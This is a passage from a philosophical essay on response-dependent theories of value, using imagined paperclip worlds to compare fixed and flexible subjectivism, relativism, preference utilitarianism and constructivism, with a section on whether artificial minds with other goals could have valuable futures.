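López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, states a similar pair of formulas. The two give the same verdicts about how things actually are and differ only about situations in which people's attitudes are different, so he proposes describing such a situation neutrally and asking which verdict seems right. In his example, our sense of humour changes so completely that *The Simpsons* no longer amuses anyone. Most people would say that the programme was no longer funny, which suggests that "funny" works flexibly. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*,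 argues that if people came to approve of torture for fun, perhaps because of a mutation or a change in the atmosphere, a flexible account would imply that it had become permissible. He thinks this is crazy, and that we should call such people depraved and disregard their reactions.

López de Sa's example keeps the group the same and changes its sense of humour, whereas the group itself can vary in one of the accounts Vallentyne describes, which refers to the agent's own society, whichever society that is. The reshaped world fits either pattern, since its inhabitants are our descendants and we might count them among "us". But the contented world contains none of us, so to get a verdict on it from its own inhabitants, we have to change the group as well as the attitudes. This is why the flexible reading above refers to those who live in the world.

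The table shows whether the sentence "The paperclip world is bad" is true for each version of that world, assuming that we would disvalue all three versions under ideal conditions and that the inhabitants of the last two would value their own.

| Version | Fixed reading, said by us | Fixed reading, said by its inhabitants | Flexible reading, said by us | Flexible reading, said by its inhabitants |
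|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world | True | Nobody to say it | Nobody to consult | Nobody to say it |
| Contented world | True | False | False | False |
| Reshaped world | True | False | False | False |

The two columns for the fixed reading differ because "as we actually are now" refers to us when we say it and to the inhabitants when they say it. Similarly, if the other candidate had won the election, people who then said "the actual president" would have been referring to that candidate.

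The flexible reading gives us nobody to consult in the empty world. Vallentyne words his version with "for any being", so an action is wrong if any being of the relevant sort would disapprove of it. If we apply that wording to the inhabitants of an empty world, it is trivially true both that every one of them would disapprove of it and that every one of them would approve, so the world would be both bad and good. If we required at least one inhabitant, it would be neither. A supporter of the flexible reading therefore needs a separate rule for worlds without minds.

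Judging the three worlds by our present values, as the fixed reading requires, does not automatically make them all bad. We still have to work out what those values imply. Most of us care whether other conscious beings are happy, and many of us think it good for people to get what they want. If we kept those concerns after becoming fully acquainted with the contented world, we might judge it fairly good.

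### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, defended a view with a similar structure in a series of online essays in 2008. He holds that "right" names a fixed standard, which he compares to a computation that takes in the facts of a situation and returns a verdict, giving weight to life, consciousness, fairness, fun and much else. Humans happen to care about that verdict, whereas a paperclip-maker cares about how many paperclips there will be. Yudkowsky thinks the human standard is too complicated for anyone to write down, and that people can be wrong about what it implies.

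He illustrated this with a parable about the Pebblesorters, a species that cares about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Pebblesorters approve of heaps of 5, 7 and 11 and scatter heaps of 8 and 9. They quarrel about large heaps and have fought wars over them. None of them can state the rule, but the reader soon notices that correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles. So the Pebblesorters can make mistakes and correct them. For example, one of them might admire a heap of 91 until somebody showed that it divides into seven rows of thirteen.

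Whether five is prime does not depend on what any Pebblesorter thinks or wants. Humans can check that five is prime and feel no urge to build a heap, without being mistaken about heaps. Yudkowsky thinks the wrongness of murder is similar. A clever enough Pebblesorter could work out that murder is wrong, in our sense of "wrong", and be unmoved. She would not be mistaken about morality either, because she is not concerned with it.

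In a later online exchange, Yudkowsky rejected the suggestion that things become valuable because somebody values them. He wrote that whether a paperclip-maker likes paperclips makes no moral difference, while things like life and consciousness do. On this view, the inhabitants of the contented world do not make paperclips good by liking them. But their happiness might still count for something, if our standard favours the happiness of conscious beings.

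Yudkowsky's remarks on universes without observers also complicate the table's rating of the empty world. He said he was generally indifferent to the exact state of such universes, but that this was a fact about him and not a truth of metaethics. A paperclip-maker would care very much how many paperclips an uninhabited universe contained, even one it could never affect. So if our values are like Yudkowsky's, the empty world is not bad in itself, though it is much worse than a world with people in it.

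Yudkowsky also considers a man who is offered a pill that would change his preferences. Suppose the man cares about fairness, and the pill would make him care about paperclips instead. If whatever he preferred were right, he could make a paperclip future right by swallowing the pill. Yudkowsky thinks the man would refuse, because the pill would change him without changing what is right. The man's preferences are about fairness, not about his own preferences, and this is an important point in favour of the fixed reading. Similarly, a person who protects a forest because she loves it does not think she could preserve its value equally well by making herself love car parks instead.

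### Whether fixing the reference is only a verbal remedy

Lewis himself wasn't satisfied with this kind of answer. He thought the most disturbing feature of a dispositional theory was that we might have been disposed to value different things, such as seasickness and petty sleaze. Lewis says his theory doesn't imply that these would then have been values, but that it comes "too close for comfort". We can block the implication by inserting "actually" into the formula, so that seasickness would still have been worthless because *we* don't value it. But Lewis thought this did more to stop us from stating the worry than to remove it.

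He was right, because we can restate the worry without applying the word "value" to what we might have pursued instead. If we had been different, we would have pursued seasickness as confidently as we now pursue friendship. We would have spoken truly in calling it "valuable", and we could have inserted "actually" into our own formula to protect it from criticism. So inserting the word gives us no reason to think we are better placed than we would have been then. Lewis partly conceded the point. Strictly speaking, he thought, nothing could have all the authority that people expect of values, so J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, was right that there are none. But we can speak more loosely and give the name to whatever comes closest to deserving it.

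Vallentyne thinks that fixing the reference turns the theory into a form of objectivism. He compares "bad" with "water". We might explain "water" by pointing to the clear stuff that we drink and that flows in our rivers, but the word refers to H2O, which would still be water in a world where people drank something else. Similarly, our disapproval may help to pick out a property, such as causing pointless pain, but that property has no necessary connection with anyone's disapproval. Vallentyne concludes that, on the fixed reading, wrongness is the property itself, and our disapproval is not part of what makes an action wrong.

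The argument relies on Vallentyne's liberal view of properties, which treats two properties as the same if nothing could have one without the other. A subjectivist could distinguish properties more finely and say that the paperclip world is bad *because* we would disvalue it, even if everything we would disvalue necessarily has some further property in common. López de Sa describes a similar disagreement about colour. Two philosophers may agree that something is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers as they actually are, but disagree about whether looking red is part of the nature of redness.

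Even if Vallentyne is right about the property, the result falls short of realism as earlier sections have used the term. If a distant people used the sound "water" for a different liquid, we would have no disagreement with them. But when the people of the contented world use "good" for a universe of paperclips, the difference seems to be more than verbal. Philosophers use a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to test whether such speakers are really disagreeing. On the fixed reading, each side is right about the property that its own word picks out, but the realist's further question, which side is right about what is worth having, has no answer.

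Fixing the reference to *now* creates a further difficulty about the past. An eighteenth-century slaveholder could also have judged by the values he and his neighbours had then. If the theory took those values as they stood, he would have spoken truly when he said that slavery was acceptable. To avoid this result, the theory needs Lewis's ideal conditions. If the slaveholder had fully imagined being a slave, he might have stopped valuing the institution, and his statement would then have been false by his own standard. That is plausible for many slaveholders, though perhaps not for all.

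But a subjectivist who uses ideal conditions to correct the slaveholder's values has to let them correct ours too. The verdict against paperclips then depends on what we would value under conditions that none of us has been in. That verdict is probably safe for the empty world, where there is no experience to become acquainted with, but it is more of a guess for the contented world.

### When "we" do not agree

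So far we have assumed that everyone alive today would react to the paperclip world in the same way. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, asks what a dispositional theory should say if this is false. Suppose that a value is whatever would produce a certain response in us, and that under ideal conditions different people would respond to different things. If "us" means everybody, then perhaps nothing is a value, because nothing produces the response in everybody, and the theory becomes an error theory. If "us" means people like the speaker, there are values-for-me and values-for-you, but nothing is simply a value. Two people arguing about what is valuable would then be talking about different things.

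Vallentyne is more relaxed about disagreement. If some of the relevant beings would approve of an action and others would disapprove, he is willing to call it neither permissible nor impermissible. Common sense has no such middle category, but he thinks common sense may be mistaken. He admits the theory becomes implausible if the middle category is too large.

How large it would be depends on which paperclip world we are judging. Nearly everyone would prefer a future with people in it to the empty world, but the contented world is likely to divide us. A hedonist who imagined it fully would presumably still value all that happiness, and someone who cares most about art or the worship of God would presumably still find it a terrible waste. If neither would change her mind under ideal conditions, "The contented world is bad" falls into Vallentyne's middle category. The problem of alien values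 then arises even among people living today.

Egan's solution is a *de se* version of the dispositional theory. A *de se* belief is a belief about oneself as oneself. Suppose that Ann and Ben are walking in a forest, and each thinks "I am lost". Their beliefs differ in that Ann's is about Ann and Ben's is about Ben, but in another sense they believe the same thing, because each attributes the property of being lost to himself or herself. Ann may be right and Ben wrong, if Ben is on the path to his own house and doesn't recognise it. Lewis had developed an account of belief on which what a person believes is always a property that she attributes to herself.

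Egan applies the idea to value. When someone judges that friendship is a value, she attributes to herself the property of being disposed to value friendship under ideal conditions. Everyone who makes the judgement self-attributes that same property, so "value" means the same thing for every speaker. But people with different dispositions can make opposite judgements and both be correct. We would therefore be correct to accept "The contented world is bad", and its inhabitants would be correct to reject that same claim. Egan thinks this avoids both the error theory and the fragmentation.

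This makes him what Jussi Suikkanen calls a "new wave" relativist, as distinct from an older subjectivist or a contextualist. A later handout, Egan (2021), *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, describes the thought behind several such views, which is that in some areas we are each largely right although we think very different things, and what it is correct to think varies between people or times. If it varies between times, someone who lived through the reshaping of the world could correctly call a universe of paperclips bad in her youth and good in her old age, even though the claim she was considering had not changed.

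The repair gives both sides a common claim to accept or reject, which the fixed reading could not do. But it is less clear that they have anything to argue about. If Ann says "I'm not lost" and Ben says "I am", he claims a property that she denies having, but nobody would call that a dispute. Egan's theory works best between people who might turn out to be alike. The hedonist and the art lover have a reason to keep talking as long as each suspects that the other would change her mind if she imagined the contented world properly. By hypothesis, neither we nor the inhabitants of that world would change our minds in this way.

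### Whether the judgement has to be neutral

On any of these versions, the people of the contented world can condemn the future we want as truly as we condemn theirs. They can also tell their own Pebblesorter parable, in which humans are the odd creatures who care about fairness, and point out that our liking for fairness doesn't increase the number of paperclips.

Defenders of the fixed reading can accept all this, because a judgement need not be neutral to be true. A vet who calls chocolate poisonous is judging by its effects on dogs. The fact that people can eat it safely doesn't make her wrong or give her a reason to leave it within a dog's reach. Defenders can add that a critic who asks which future is *really* better, by no standard in particular, is asking for a measurement without a unit. Lewis, at least, never expected morality to be neutral. He described our moral aims as egocentric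 when discussing whether we should care about evils in other possible worlds, which he believed to be as real as our own. As Nolan explains, Lewis meant this broadly enough to include concern for one's family, country or the inhabitants of one's planet.

This seems to me a good answer to the charge that our verdict is not true, but it lets people accept the verdict without changing what they do. Once the vet explains that she means poisonous to dogs, everyone agrees with her, including people who are eating chocolate. If we explain that we mean bad by the standard of human beings alive today, the inhabitants of the contented world can agree with us and go on making paperclips. That may not matter for deciding how *we* should act, since the standard is ours and already motivates us.

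It matters more to someone whose values are in between. Suppose the change that produces the reshaped world is half complete, and a woman who loves both music and paperclips wonders which love to encourage in her children. We could truthfully tell her that music is better by our standard, and her great-grandchildren could tell her with equal truth that paperclips are better by theirs. On the fixed reading, her question is about what she would value now under ideal conditions. If she would still love both, our values and those of her great-grandchildren do not help her to choose.

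## Letting the values of future people count

The woman who loves both music and paperclips might leave the decision to her great-grandchildren, who will have to live in the reshaped world. She might do this because she thinks their values are the standard for judging their world, so that it is good if they approve of it, which is the flexible reading of subjectivism. Or she might still judge their world by her own values, one of which is that people should get what they want. She would then be like a host who cooks fish for his guests because they like it and he believes a host should please his guests. He could still refuse to cook whale, however much they liked it.

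On the flexible reading, a world cannot be bad if its people approve of it after suitable reflection. Someone can care about those people's wishes without accepting this reading, and weigh the wishes against other things.

### Reasons to accept the flexible reading

Like "funny", words such as "tasty", "comfortable" and "fashionable" seem to work flexibly, and López de Sa thinks that "good" does too. He imagines that someone called Santi tells him a lie that he would value if he reflected on it properly. He then imagines that he had been stricter about honesty and would not have valued the lie on reflection. His intuition is that the lie, which is actually good, would not have been good in that situation. Many people say they don't share such intuitions, and López de Sa offers two considerations that might change their minds.

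One concerns motivation. He follows Lewis in thinking that it is part of our concept of value that, weakness of will aside, we would desire whatever is good if we reflected on it properly. Suppose we had been the sort of people who do not care about friendship, even on reflection. On the fixed reading, friendship would still have been good, because we value it as we actually are. But we would not have desired it, so value and desire would have come apart, which López de Sa thinks is impossible. On the flexible reading they cannot come apart, because what is good in a situation depends on what people in that situation would value. (He counts the fixed reading as a kind of realism, and his argument is against both.)

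A defender of the fixed reading can answer that our word "good" needs a connection only with *our* desires, since we are the ones who use it. This seems right, but it has an odd consequence for the reshaped world. We could truly say that taking up the cello would be good for one of its inhabitants, even if she reflected as carefully as anyone can and still found the idea unattractive. Those who think that what is good for someone must be able to attract them will see this as a reason to use her values instead.

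López de Sa's other consideration is about explanation. The redness of tomatoes may help to explain why people are disposed to see them as red. But we would not normally explain why people are disposed to laugh at certain things by saying that those things are funny. We would look for some other feature, such as an unexpected connection between ideas. López de Sa thinks goodness is like funniness in this respect. Our valuing friendship presumably has complicated causes, and the fact that friendship is good is not one of them. We should expect this on the flexible reading, since a property that depends on our dispositions cannot also have produced them.

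Realists like Enoch will not be persuaded, because they already accept that values may explain nothing and think we have other grounds for believing in them. López de Sa concedes that this reply is fair. He does not claim to have refuted realism, and he doubts anyone will find a stronger argument for or against it than an appeal to such intuitions and their consequences.

López de Sa uses "we" to mean the people who are disposed to value the matter at issue exactly as the speaker does. His arguments therefore apply less directly to the contented world, whose inhabitants were never part of that group. The argument from motivation still gives some support to consulting them. The examples about humour and taste give less, because they involve changes in people who were already part of the group.

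The flexible reading is probably correct for some of what future people will enjoy. If they find a certain bend in the wire hilarious, then it is hilarious in their world, and the fact that we don't laugh doesn't count against them. The point of a joke is to amuse those who hear it, but it is much less obvious that the point of a civilisation is to win the approval of those who live in it. Someone who denies that claim about civilisations can still accept everything López de Sa says about jokes.

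### Descendants who differ from us

The economist Robin Hanson argues from history that we should be more relaxed about strange descendants. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of computer-simulated human minds, he points out that foragers would have found many of farmers' habits bizarre or immoral, and that farmers would have thought the same of many of ours. He thinks these changes owed less to moral progress than people suppose, and more to adaptation to new circumstances. We should expect our descendants to shock us too. But few of us think our lives are worse because our ancestors would have disapproved of them, and since we would not have accepted a veto from our ancestors, it would be inconsistent to claim one over our descendants.

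The argument also reveals a bias in how we see the past. We judge the changes that produced our values by those same values, so most of them look like improvements. The people of the reshaped world will see their own history as an improvement for the same reason. If their approval doesn't prove that their history was an improvement, our approval of our own history doesn't prove that ours was.

However, denying ancestors a veto does not make descendants always right. A medieval villager who saw a modern city might object to its irreligion and to the number of people who eat alone. Most of us would dismiss the first complaint and take the second seriously. We judge each complaint on its merits, which would be pointless if the residents' approval settled the matter. Hanson's argument supports humility about our values, which a realist or a defender of the fixed reading can also accept.

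The historical changes were also smaller than the ones in our example. Foragers, farmers and office workers have all loved their children and enjoyed food, music and company. We can't infer much about a nearly complete change in values from the fact that people have coped with a partial one. Hopster argues that speculation about how values might change should keep to realistic possibilities, and suggests that the study of future values needs a better historical understanding of moral change. The paperclip worlds would certainly be excluded. That matters for predicting what our descendants will be like, but it matters less for deciding whether their approval is *enough* to make a future good, since a general claim of that kind has to hold in strange cases as well.

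### Popper and moral futurism

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked a cruder way of deferring to the future, which he called *moral futurism*. It holds that the right values are the ones that will prevail. He discussed it in his chapter on the moral theory of historicism, his term for the belief that history follows laws that allow us to predict its general course. He thought moral futurism was a version of the doctrine that might is right, with future might in place of present might.

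His main objection is that we cannot learn what to support from a prediction. Suppose a historian in 1940 had good evidence that a dictatorship would conquer the world and teach every later generation to admire it. A moral futurist would have to conclude that the dictatorship was right. If the evidence changed in 1943, he would have to conclude that its opponents had been right all along. Most people would think the historian had learned only who was likely to win, not who deserved to. If the futurist replies that we should adopt the values of the future *because* they are the values of the future, he is making a moral judgement that the prediction does not support.

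Popper applied the criticism to Marx, but with some sympathy. According to SuperSummary's study guide *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he thought Marx's criticism of capitalism amounted to a moral condemnation, because Marx saw capitalism as a form of slavery. A person can object to slavery without knowing how history will end. But according to a passage in Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, Marx's theory also helps to bring socialism about, by making people aware of the coming change and the parts they will play in it. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) summarises Popper as warning that historicism lets leaders excuse any amount of present suffering by pointing to a glorious future.

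A moral futurist judges the present by the values of the future. Supporters of the flexible reading can reply that they judge each period by its own values. On their view, a leader who starves a province for the sake of its grandchildren is doing something bad by the standard that applies to his own time, whatever the grandchildren think of him. If two futures are possible, we judge each by the values of the people who would live in it, and the values more likely to prevail get no extra weight.

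This is a good answer to Popper, but it doesn't tell us how to choose between futures. Suppose we could bring about either a world of concerts or a world of paperclips, and the people of each would approve of their own world. On the flexible reading, both would be good, and we would have no standard for ranking them, since each world's standard applies only to that world. We could rank them by how strongly their inhabitants would approve, but then the best future would be the one with the most enthusiastic population, which leads to a worse problem.

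### Producing people who approve

Suppose a ruler has poisoned a river. He could pay to clean it, or he could spend less and arrange for the next generation to grow up loving dead rivers. If that generation's values are the standard, both policies lead to a good future. The same method would work for slums, ugly buildings or a universe of paperclips. For almost any state of the world, there could be people who would approve of it, so a ruler with enough control over genes and upbringing could make almost any of them count as good without improving it. If this *self-validation objection* succeeds, calling a future good means only that its people's values suit their circumstances.

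Subjectivists have several replies. The most natural is to require, as Lewis's ideal conditions do, that the approval would survive full imaginative acquaintance with the alternatives. If the ruler taught people to love dead rivers by telling them that living ones cause plague, their approval would not survive, and the future would not be good. But a more thorough ruler could, without lying, produce people who have swum in a clean river, know exactly what it is like and still prefer the dead one. Nobody deceives anybody in the contented world either, so this reply leaves its rating unchanged.

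Another reply is to discount values that people acquired in the wrong way, for instance through conditioning. We would then have to say which ways are wrong and why, which a later section discusses. This reply also changes the theory, because if the people of the reshaped world see nothing wrong with how they came by their values, a rule that discounts those values must come from something other than their own values.

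*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* makes a more radical suggestion about cases in which someone manipulates another person's attitudes to match what that person already has. On what the article calls *preference-affecting* views, it is good to satisfy people's existing preferences but neutral to create new preferences and satisfy those. On these views, the ruler does no good by producing people who love dead rivers. If he does it by altering people who love clean rivers, he makes things worse for them, because he replaces their preferences instead of satisfying them.

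The article also answers two reasons for dismissing such cases. The first is that we can't compare a person's welfare before and after so great a change in her attitudes. If so, we would have no more reason to prevent the manipulation than to carry it out, which few people would accept. The second is that the cases are too unrealistic. The article replies that it seems reasonably likely that people will be able to reprogram artificial minds.

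Preference-affecting views have serious drawbacks. Everyone in the contented world is new, so satisfying their preferences does not count in that world's favour, and the same would be true of a future full of happy human beings. If creating a frustrated preference were also neutral, there would be no objection to creating people who spend their lives longing for things they can never have. A supporter could treat new frustrations as bad and new satisfactions as neutral. But without a further exception, an empty universe would then be better than a flourishing civilisation in which one person had a single minor frustration.

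Without such a restriction, even well-meaning people could end up in the ruler's position. niplav imagines that genes partly determine how much people want to have been born, and that parents can select embryos for those genes. If the preferences of possible people count, it seems we should make humanity grow as fast as possible and fill it with people who are extremely keen to exist. These people really would be glad to be alive, but the argument for creating them would depend on a preference we had given them.

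A supporter of the flexible reading can also accept the conclusion and try to make it less shocking. They can say that the ruler is blameworthy by the standards of the people he wronged, but that the world he leaves behind is good. People born after a conquest can have excellent lives, and we can condemn the conqueror without denying this. That reply may be right about the conquest, where the descendants' lives contain ordinary goods, but it is harder to defend when the only thing in a world's favor is that someone designed its people to like it.

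### Caring about what future people want

Suppose we keep our own values as the standard but also give weight to future people's wishes. We can still hold that a ruler should clean the river even though he could make people love it dirty. A realist can care about future people's wishes too. But we have to decide what we care about in their lives, and that depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it.

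A speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking gives the usual classification. *Hedonists* think that well-being is feeling good. *Desire theorists*, or preference theorists, think that it is getting what you want. *Objective-list theorists* think that a good life contains certain specific things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, and that these are good for a person even if she would rather have something else. (The word "objective" here does not imply realism. A subjectivist can have a list, if she values these things in other people's lives.)

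Hedonists and desire theorists usually recommend much the same life. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* estimates that its author's selfish preferences agree with his pleasure about 90% of the time. But the two camps disagree about a monk who chooses to fast for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, or someone who refuses to enter a machine that would give her a lifetime of blissful illusions. Hedonists think such people are giving up some of their own good, while desire theorists think they may not be.

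Desire theorists also have to say which desires count. In the online discussion *Let's pretend that you are a utilitarian*, one contributor notes that if you kick a puppy and I never find out, you have thwarted one of my goals, but on many reasonable accounts you have not made my life worse. Similarly, a person in the contented world wants the universe to contain paperclips, even in galaxies she will never visit. If only desires about her own life count, those distant paperclips don't benefit her, and much of the apparent benefit of her world disappears. If all her desires count, every new paperclip might be good for her. But then a person who wants *as many paperclips as possible* may never be fully satisfied, because there could always be more, whereas we have assumed that the inhabitants are glad to have the paperclips they have.

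The table applies the theories to the three versions of the paperclip world. It covers only how well things go for the people in each world, so it leaves out any value a world might have apart from its inhabitants.

| Theory | Empty world | Contented world | Reshaped world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No welfare, because nobody feels anything | Good, if being glad about paperclips feels pleasant | Good on the same condition, although people may have suffered during the change |
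| Desire satisfaction | No welfare, unless a machine without experiences can have desires that count | Good, because people have what they want most | Good for the inhabitants, although their ancestors' hopes for the future came to nothing |
| Objective list | No welfare | Depends on how much friendship, knowledge and so on there is besides paperclips | Depends on the same things, and on how much of them people lost |

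If we counted the goals of machines without experiences, the empty world could be excellent for its machines. Most people would take that as a reason not to count those goals. But if they don't count, experience seems to matter as well as desire, and a desire theorist has to explain why.

### A worked example

Comparing the contented world with a *familiar world*, where people live roughly as fortunate people do today, shows how much the theories can disagree. Each world has 10 billion people who live for 80 years. All the numbers are invented.

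We measure enjoyment on a scale where 0 is neutral and 10 is the best experience possible. The average year scores 7 in the contented world and 5 in the familiar one. So an 80-year life contains 560 points of enjoyment in the contented world (7 × 80) and 400 in the familiar one (5 × 80).

To score desires, we give each person 100 points to divide among the things she wants, according to how much she wants them. Her score is the points for satisfied desires minus the points for frustrated ones. People in the contented world have 95 points of satisfied desires and 5 of frustrated ones, for a score of 90. People in the familiar world want many things that conflict with one another or that they cannot have, so they have 65 points of satisfied desires and 35 of frustrated ones, for a score of 30.

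Our objective list contains friendship, knowledge, achievement and the appreciation of beauty, and a life can score up to 10 for each. People in the contented world work alone and know little except how to bend wire, so they score 1, 2, 1 and 0, a total of 4. People in the familiar world score 6, 5, 5 and 6, a total of 22.

| Measure | Contented world, per person | Familiar world, per person | Contented world, total | Familiar world, total |
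|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 560 | 400 | 5.6 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Desires satisfied minus desires frustrated | 90 | 30 | 900 billion | 300 billion |
| Objective goods | 4 | 22 | 40 billion | 220 billion |

The contented world is better than the familiar world according to hedonism and desire theory, but much worse according to the objective list. Adding the three rows together would be a mistake because their units are unrelated. The hedonist and the objective-list theorist agree about what happens in both worlds but disagree about which of those things make a life better.

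The poor result on the third measure could change under different assumptions. If the people of the contented world were as loyal to their friends as we are and knew as much, their scores would be 6, 5, 1 and 0, raising their total from 4 to 12. An objective-list theorist who counted making an excellent paperclip as a real achievement would raise it further.

Population size matters too. Suppose that people who want only paperclips need so few resources that the contented world can hold 100 billion of them. Its total for objective goods is then 400 billion, compared with the familiar world's 220 billion, even though each life still scores only 4. The contented world would need 55 billion people to match the familiar world's total. Someone who thinks the best future is the one with the largest sum of welfare would therefore have to prefer the larger contented world on all three theories, while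 someone who cares about the average would not. Many people will find it hard to believe that adding more barren lives could make up for their barrenness, and they might take this as an objection to adding up welfare at all.

### Artificial minds with other goals

The same questions arise about artificial minds, which might one day form most of the population. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want), published an essay on whether an unaligned AI might still be morally valuable, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later examined. Christiano noted that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thought this feeling came from comparing them with our children, and that comparing them with the companies we create would be just as accurate. Few people would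 be moved by an automated soft-drinks company filling the galaxy and maximising its profits.

But Christiano did think that some successors with other values could deserve to inherit the future. In his example, we simulate an Earth until a civilisation evolves there, then test whether its people are "nice", meaning that they would hand control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. If they are, we let them take over. The test favours people who would treat us as we propose to treat them, whether or not they like what we like, so some who love paperclips would pass and some who love music would fail.

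A utilitarian can argue for a more generous conclusion. If only the total amount of happiness or satisfied preference matters, it makes no difference in itself whose preferences they are or whether they resemble ours. An AI that wants something pointless might still enjoy getting it, as people enjoy completing a collection of bottle tops. On this view, making AI systems share human goals would improve the future only if it made conscious or happy minds more common. It might, but this is not obvious. Evolution seems to have produced consciousness more than once, in animals as different as octopuses and mammals, so consciousness may not be rare in complex minds. And few people want to fill the universe with happiness. Most want good lives for themselves and their families, and they breed large numbers of animals for food. An AI trained on human writing is also unlikely to end up with a goal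 as alien as making paperclips.

This argument is weakest where it relies on happiness as a side effect. If nobody in a future is trying to make minds happy, the amount of happiness depends on which minds are most useful for some other purpose. Those minds might be unconscious, as in the empty world, or they might suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and a system that needed workers and did not care about them might build them to feel it. If even a modest number of people in a human future were trying to create good lives, they might well produce more happiness than would arise by accident. The contented world is good on two of the three theories because we stipulated that its people are content, and we can't assume that a real future devoted to paperclips would be like that.

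### Counting every preference equally

Choosing a theory of welfare for future people still imposes something on them. An aunt who believes in objective goods, for example, will send her nephew a violin even though he asked for paperclips. One way to try to avoid this is *preference utilitarianism*, which aims to give everyone what they want and weighs each preference only by its strength. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, discusses its appeal in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). ("Clippy" is a nickname for a paperclip-maximising AI.) People who doubt that there are objective values may dislike forcing their own arbitrary will on the world, and a compromise between everybody's wills can seem to restore the impartiality they thought they had lost.

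Carlsmith believes that the attraction fades on closer inspection, and that the theory founders on possible people, on paperclippers and above all on sadists.

Possible people are a problem because we partly decide who will exist. A possible being might prefer that we never create it, if creating it would use up metal that could become paperclips. If we count the preferences of all possible beings, we have to include beings with every conceivable goal, and for each one that would rank futures in a certain order, another would rank them in reverse. If we count only the beings who will actually exist, we can change which future is best by choosing whom to create, as the ruler did with his river.

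Paperclippers are a problem even if we count only those who already exist. Suppose that a vast number of them live in distant galaxies and will never learn what happens here. A preference utilitarian would have to turn hospitals and concert halls into paperclip factories for their sake, if there were enough of them. The contributor to *Let’s pretend that you are a utilitarian* would be very surprised if most utilitarians accepted such an obligation, even in a world where paperclippers made up 99.99% of all agents. (The comment sets aside strategic reasons for cooperating with them.)

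The case of the sadists has the same structure. Suppose a prisoner's desire not to be tortured has a strength of one million, and a billion sadists on remote planets each have a desire of strength one that somebody torture him. The sadists will never find out whether it happened. The sum favours torture by a thousand to one. A preference utilitarian could decide to ignore sadistic desires, and most people would approve. But he would be ignoring them because *he* thinks they are bad, and he adopted the theory to avoid deciding which desires deserve to count.

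Carlsmith thinks that being nice partly means giving some weight to the preferences of beings whose values differ from ours, for the sake of those beings. If we woke up among aliens, the fact that they did not want to die would be a reason not to kill them, whatever they wanted to do with their lives. He suggests that we should try to be agents whom aliens would not fear if they discovered that they were about to create us. On his view, we should treat beings with other values with respect, and help them on their own terms when we would give up little by doing so, without adopting their values as our own.

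Carlsmith applies this to artificial minds as well. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an extremely advanced AI might do what human beings would want if they were wiser and better informed, and he thought it should consult all of humanity, not just its programmers. Carlsmith asks why it should consult only humans if we already share the world with AI systems that matter morally. If we exclude those systems because their values differ from ours and their influence would make the future worse by our standards, the same reasoning would justify excluding the many human beings whose values the programmers don't share.

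Carlsmith's most useful example here is a version of the contented world that begins with people who could be our neighbors. He imagines a sect that appeared in the 1960s, whose members are kind, honest and law-abiding, and who spend their spare money on paperclips, which they keep in boxes stacked in their back gardens. From a liberal point of view, this is no more of a problem than stamp collecting, and people who object to it are meddling. But the members are also unusually productive and cooperative. Without cheating or coercing anyone, they come to own most of the economy, and eventually most of the resources of the future. Nobody suffers, and everyone else keeps a large and secure space in which to live as they like, but nearly everything else becomes paperclips.

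A preference utilitarian might have to welcome this result if the sect were large enough. On the flexible reading, its members' approval would make the world they built good. Carlsmith calls it "a catastrophic waste of potential", but he does not think this judgement would entitle us to treat the sect like an invader. He compares the contest for distant galaxies to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, where each may try to get there first but neither may shoot at the other's ships.

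## Constructivism: what follows from a valuer's own standpoint

Constructivists think that a being's values have consequences it may never have noticed, and that truths about what it has reason to do are truths about those consequences. A being can therefore be pleased with what it has done and still be wrong by its own standards. Suppose a member of Carlsmith's paperclip-loving sect wants her paperclips to last forever, but has spent thirty years making them out of steel that rusts. She may be delighted with her life's work, but her own values give her a reason to buy better wire. On this view, if a being has worked out the consequences of its values correctly, nothing outside its standpoint can show that it is wrong.

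The approach grew out of political philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, John Rawls held that principles of justice are the ones that free and equal citizens would agree to if they did not know who they were or what they deeply cared about. *Two Essays on Constructivism* (Sankaran 2014) explains that Street calls such a view *restricted* constructivism. It takes some values for granted, here freedom and equality, and derives others from them. This doesn't help us judge the paperclip world, whose inhabitants may not care about either. Street wants a theory that assumes no particular values, only a creature that takes some things to be good or bad, better or worse.

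She set out her theory in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). A consideration is a reason for someone to act when, and because, the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny by her other judgements about reasons. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls this a subjectivist view, since a person's reasons depend on what she in fact values. That is fair, but it differs from Lewis's kind of subjectivism. Lewis asked what we would be disposed to value if we imagined a thing as fully as we could, which is partly a question about how minds react. A music lover who imagined a lifetime of wire-bending might end up loving paperclips, and for Lewis this would count in favour of paperclips. For Street it would show only that imagining things can change people. She would ask whether the music lover's existing judgements support making paperclips. (Once the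 exercise had changed those judgements, the music lover would have different reasons.)

### Being wrong by one's own lights

Street's main example is a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. She can do so only by plane, but she doesn't know this and thinks she has no reason to go near an airport. Street holds that she does have a reason to catch a plane, and that this reason follows from her own judgement, because judging that you must reach an end includes accepting that you must do whatever is necessary to reach it. Sankaran adds that a thirsty person who has never heard of chemistry has a reason to drink H2O, even if she would deny having one.

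Nobody could knowingly reject such a connection. Suppose the woman, fully aware of the facts, said that she must get to Rome, that only a plane will get her there, and that she has no reason at all to board one. On Street's view, she would have failed to make a judgement about her reasons, even an eccentric one, much as someone who calls a man a married bachelor has failed to describe him.

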